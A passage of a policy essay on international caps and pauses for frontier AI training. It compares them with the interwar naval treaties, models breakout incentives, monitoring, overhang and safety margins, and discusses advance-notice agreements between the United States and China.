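If both countries build up to the cap, the agreement has not necessarily failed. In the payoff example, a country that stays below the cap while its rival builds up to it loses 5 units, but if both reach the cap, each loses only 2. Without a cap, they would face the same choice at the next level, and each could lose another 2 units in every further round. Preventing those rounds is a good reason to have a cap, if systems at the cap are safe.

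Gan adds the risk of catastrophe, which he assumes is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. With his assumed values for survival, control and cost, each country gets the following payoffs:

| This country's choice | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0. A country that pauses alone gets 0.6. If both keep an agreement to pause, each gets 2.5, minus the cost of monitoring. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, because a country that is caught returns to the race and its payoff of 1.0. But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in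 three.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed an agreement meant to bring rivals to the same level of AI. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group calls a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, they agree to this in 2029 and stop in 2035 at the level of top human experts. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, so rivals would be equal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim as giving both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

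However, equality can make a pause harder to enforce. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that breaks out later needs less time to overtake. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Once it drops below 6.9 months, in month 19, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time is only 4.4 months at the outset, and the agreement can't begin unless monitoring becomes cheaper. These dates depend on invented national payoffs. The decline in the time available to respond is a more robust result, because Gan finds it in every variant where there is any such time at the start.

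An agreement that brings rivals closer in capability removes one reason to race, but it also gives each less time to respond if the other cheats. The naval treaties had less of this problem because a cruiser took about three years to build.

### When the cap is in the wrong place

If the drafters set the cap too high, the countries that build up to it will all reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose each developer with a model at the cap has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody can contain. With ten developers, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent if the risks are independent. If all ten models shared the same flaw, it would be nearer 2 per cent, since either all of them would fail or none would.

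Rivals several months apart have a chance to learn from one another. If the leader's system behaves dangerously, the others can stop before they build one like it. Rivals that converge have less time to do this. A dangerous AI system could also harm people other than its developers, whereas a bad treaty cruiser mostly endangered the sailors of the navy that built it.

Developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, so they may also build a more capable model than they intended. That would break no rule under a compute cap, but under a capability cap, a developer that aims just below the limit could exceed it unintentionally.

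Accidental breaches can end an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A lab whose model turned out more capable than a cap allowed would have to convince a rival government that the breach was a mistake, and that government would have to decide quickly whether to believe the lab.

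As AI methods improve, a cap that was safe when the parties signed it may permit a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which works from MIRI's proposal, would therefore also restrict research, including work on spreading one training run across distant computers. The cruiser treaty did not need to restrict research on ship design, because better design could not turn a 10,000-ton ship into a battleship.

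### A cap that one developer sets for itself

A developer that promises on its own not to train beyond some level doesn't create a target. Its rivals may speed up if they see a chance to overtake it, but they have no reason to stop at the same level. Unlike one developer's promise, an agreed cap stops the rivals at the same point and lets each of them infer what the others are likely to have.

One-sided restraint can increase the danger. Gan simulates a leading country that slows down whenever the monthly risk from its own AI would exceed a ceiling. If the follower's risks are ignored, the ceiling lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But when the simulation includes a follower that keeps racing, the chance that either country causes one rises from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous, which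 lets the follower catch up with weaker safety research. The simulation assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so it doesn't show that one-sided restraint always backfires.

History also gives reason to doubt that rivals would follow another country's example. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that countries mostly kept the laws of war when their opponents did. Britain tried to lead by example with its small cruisers in the early 1930s, but gave up after about three years.

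### Overhang

Another objection is "overhang", the idea that progress stored up during a restriction would arrive all at once when governments lifted it. Belrose made this a main part of her case against a pause. She wrote that the computing power a dollar bought in graphics chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, if governments banned larger training runs but let chip makers keep improving their chips, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the ban ended, developers could jump to far stronger models before anyone had learned to handle the ones in between.

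She accepted that governments could lift the ban gradually, but thought this would reduce the problem, not remove it, and doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. She also argued that safety researchers need strong models to test their ideas on, and that before large language models they produced mostly theory that later proved of little use.

In online discussions of this question, one commenter pointed to the 141 aircraft carriers that the United States built after the naval treaties ended, compared with ten battleships. He argued that aircraft had kept improving while few ships were built, so progress in aircraft and ships combined suddenly. A researcher who had looked for overhang in other technologies then examined total naval tonnage. The figures seemed to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. They proved too unreliable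 to use because they mixed warships with supply ships and contained large errors. Naval Gazing's author objected that the Americans built so many carriers because they were at war.

The American building plans of 1936 support him, since they show no rush as the limits lapsed. Japan did time ships for 1937, but those ships were preparation for the known end of a limit rather than progress that had accumulated under it.

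Supporters of a pause make several replies to Belrose. Even after a large jump, AI would be less advanced than if work had continued without a pause, a point the commenter who cited the carriers accepted. An international body could allow safety researchers extra computing for particular experiments. It could also decide how quickly to raise the limit, which would give it some control over the size of the jump.

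Gan's model lets us compare the two sides' assumptions. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after three years there is 64 times as much. A stage of progress that would have taken 18 months at the start then takes about three and a half months. Despite this large overhang, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 80 per cent in an open race to 2.3 per cent, because three years of safety research make every later step less dangerous.

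But the model leaves out both of Belrose's concerns. It assumes that safety research proceeds at a steady pace without stronger models to study, and that a rapid climb through the stages is no more dangerous in itself than a slow one. The result also depends on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. After a two-year pause, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 7 per cent if it does, and 79 per cent if the other country carries on to the end. The main disagreement is therefore about how much safety researchers could learn from the models they would be allowed to have. A cap would be better for them than a freeze on all training, because developers could keep building and studying models up to the limit.

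### Remedies modelled on the London treaty

In 1930 the naval powers added total limits and separate categories. Under a total limit on computing, each large training run would leave less for other uses, which in the payoff example is enough to stop both countries building. The countries would also have to agree on shares. A cap on each model is the same for everyone, but a total in proportion to existing chips would preserve the American lead, and China could object as Japan did to its 60 per cent. The total would also cover hospitals, banks and universities that use the same chips. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon to count and cap, because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. That criticism seems strong against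 total limits, which would ration an entire industry, but weaker against a cap on the largest runs, which few users would notice.

Separate categories would let governments restrict general AI while permitting systems for medicine or driving. But further training can change a model's purpose more cheaply than Japan changed *Mogami*'s guns. The wording of the boundary matters. As Lamberth and Scharre recount, a ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The later ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far, forbids weapons designed to blind and sets no limit on a laser's power. A rule about purpose is harder to evade by redesign, but inspectors have to establish what a developer intended.

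A safety margin reduces the risk of overshoot. Suppose the danger begins at 100 on some test of ability, and developers' forecasts of a model's score have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that aims for 95 will exceed 100 about 31 per cent of the time, and one that aims for 80 about 2 per cent. With ten developers, the chance that at least one exceeds 100 is about 97 per cent if they all aim for 95 and 21 per cent if they all aim for 80. Competition would push each developer towards 95, so the margin has to be in the law. If developers are going to build up to the legal limit, its drafters should set it at a level they would be content for many developers to approach.

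The last remedy is to revise the cap on a schedule. To keep abilities constant while methods improve threefold a year, an agency would have to cut the compute cap by two-thirds annually. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then fall in a little over four years to 10^22, below which MIRI's draft requires no monitoring. Revision alone can't keep up for long, which is the best argument for restricting research as well. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors evaluate models trained between those two levels, so that the agency could track how quickly methods were improving and adjust the thresholds.

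Finke imagines a cap that rises in steps, each conditional on progress in safety, and expects companies to work towards meeting the condition whatever its purpose. In an experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the system to the public, several people managed it within five days. A rule that relied on the first test would have raised the cap too soon.

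Gan's results suggest that the reviews should also cover how the countries monitor each other, and that the first review should come well before month 19. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, his agreement lasts until about month 25, because keeping it becomes safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until about month 32. The AI Futures Project's pause would last five years, longer than in either case.

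### Warning instead of a cap

Governments that can't agree on a cap might still agree to warn each other. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors follow it, but neither would have to stop training. He calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but thinks it could make surprises less damaging. The threshold would also mostly avoid becoming a target, because training a model of exactly that size wouldn't protect a country from being outclassed. Some developers might still stay just below it to avoid being monitored.

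An agreement to give advance notice is attractive when both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead would become permanent. If the leader believes it could gain a lasting monopoly, giving notice only helps its rival respond. The leader would then refuse the agreement, and would presumably refuse a cap too, since it would give up more under a cap.

Daley is mainly concerned that better monitoring can make agreement harder. To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors may need to see how many chips a laboratory has and how it connects and uses them. That information also shows how fast the country could mobilise. As AI improves, analysts can extract more secrets from the same records. Governments therefore share less, rivals become less sure of compliance, and opponents at home demand closer inspection.

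Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. For AI, Daley suggests monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a country has complied, and joint testing of it before negotiators take fixed positions. He does not claim that it would work against a determined government. Scientists spent two decades on similar joint work for the nuclear test ban, much longer than AI negotiators are likely to have.

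A warning must also come in time. If inspectors discover a training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other country can no longer prevent it. The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Daley's proposal would require notice before training began.
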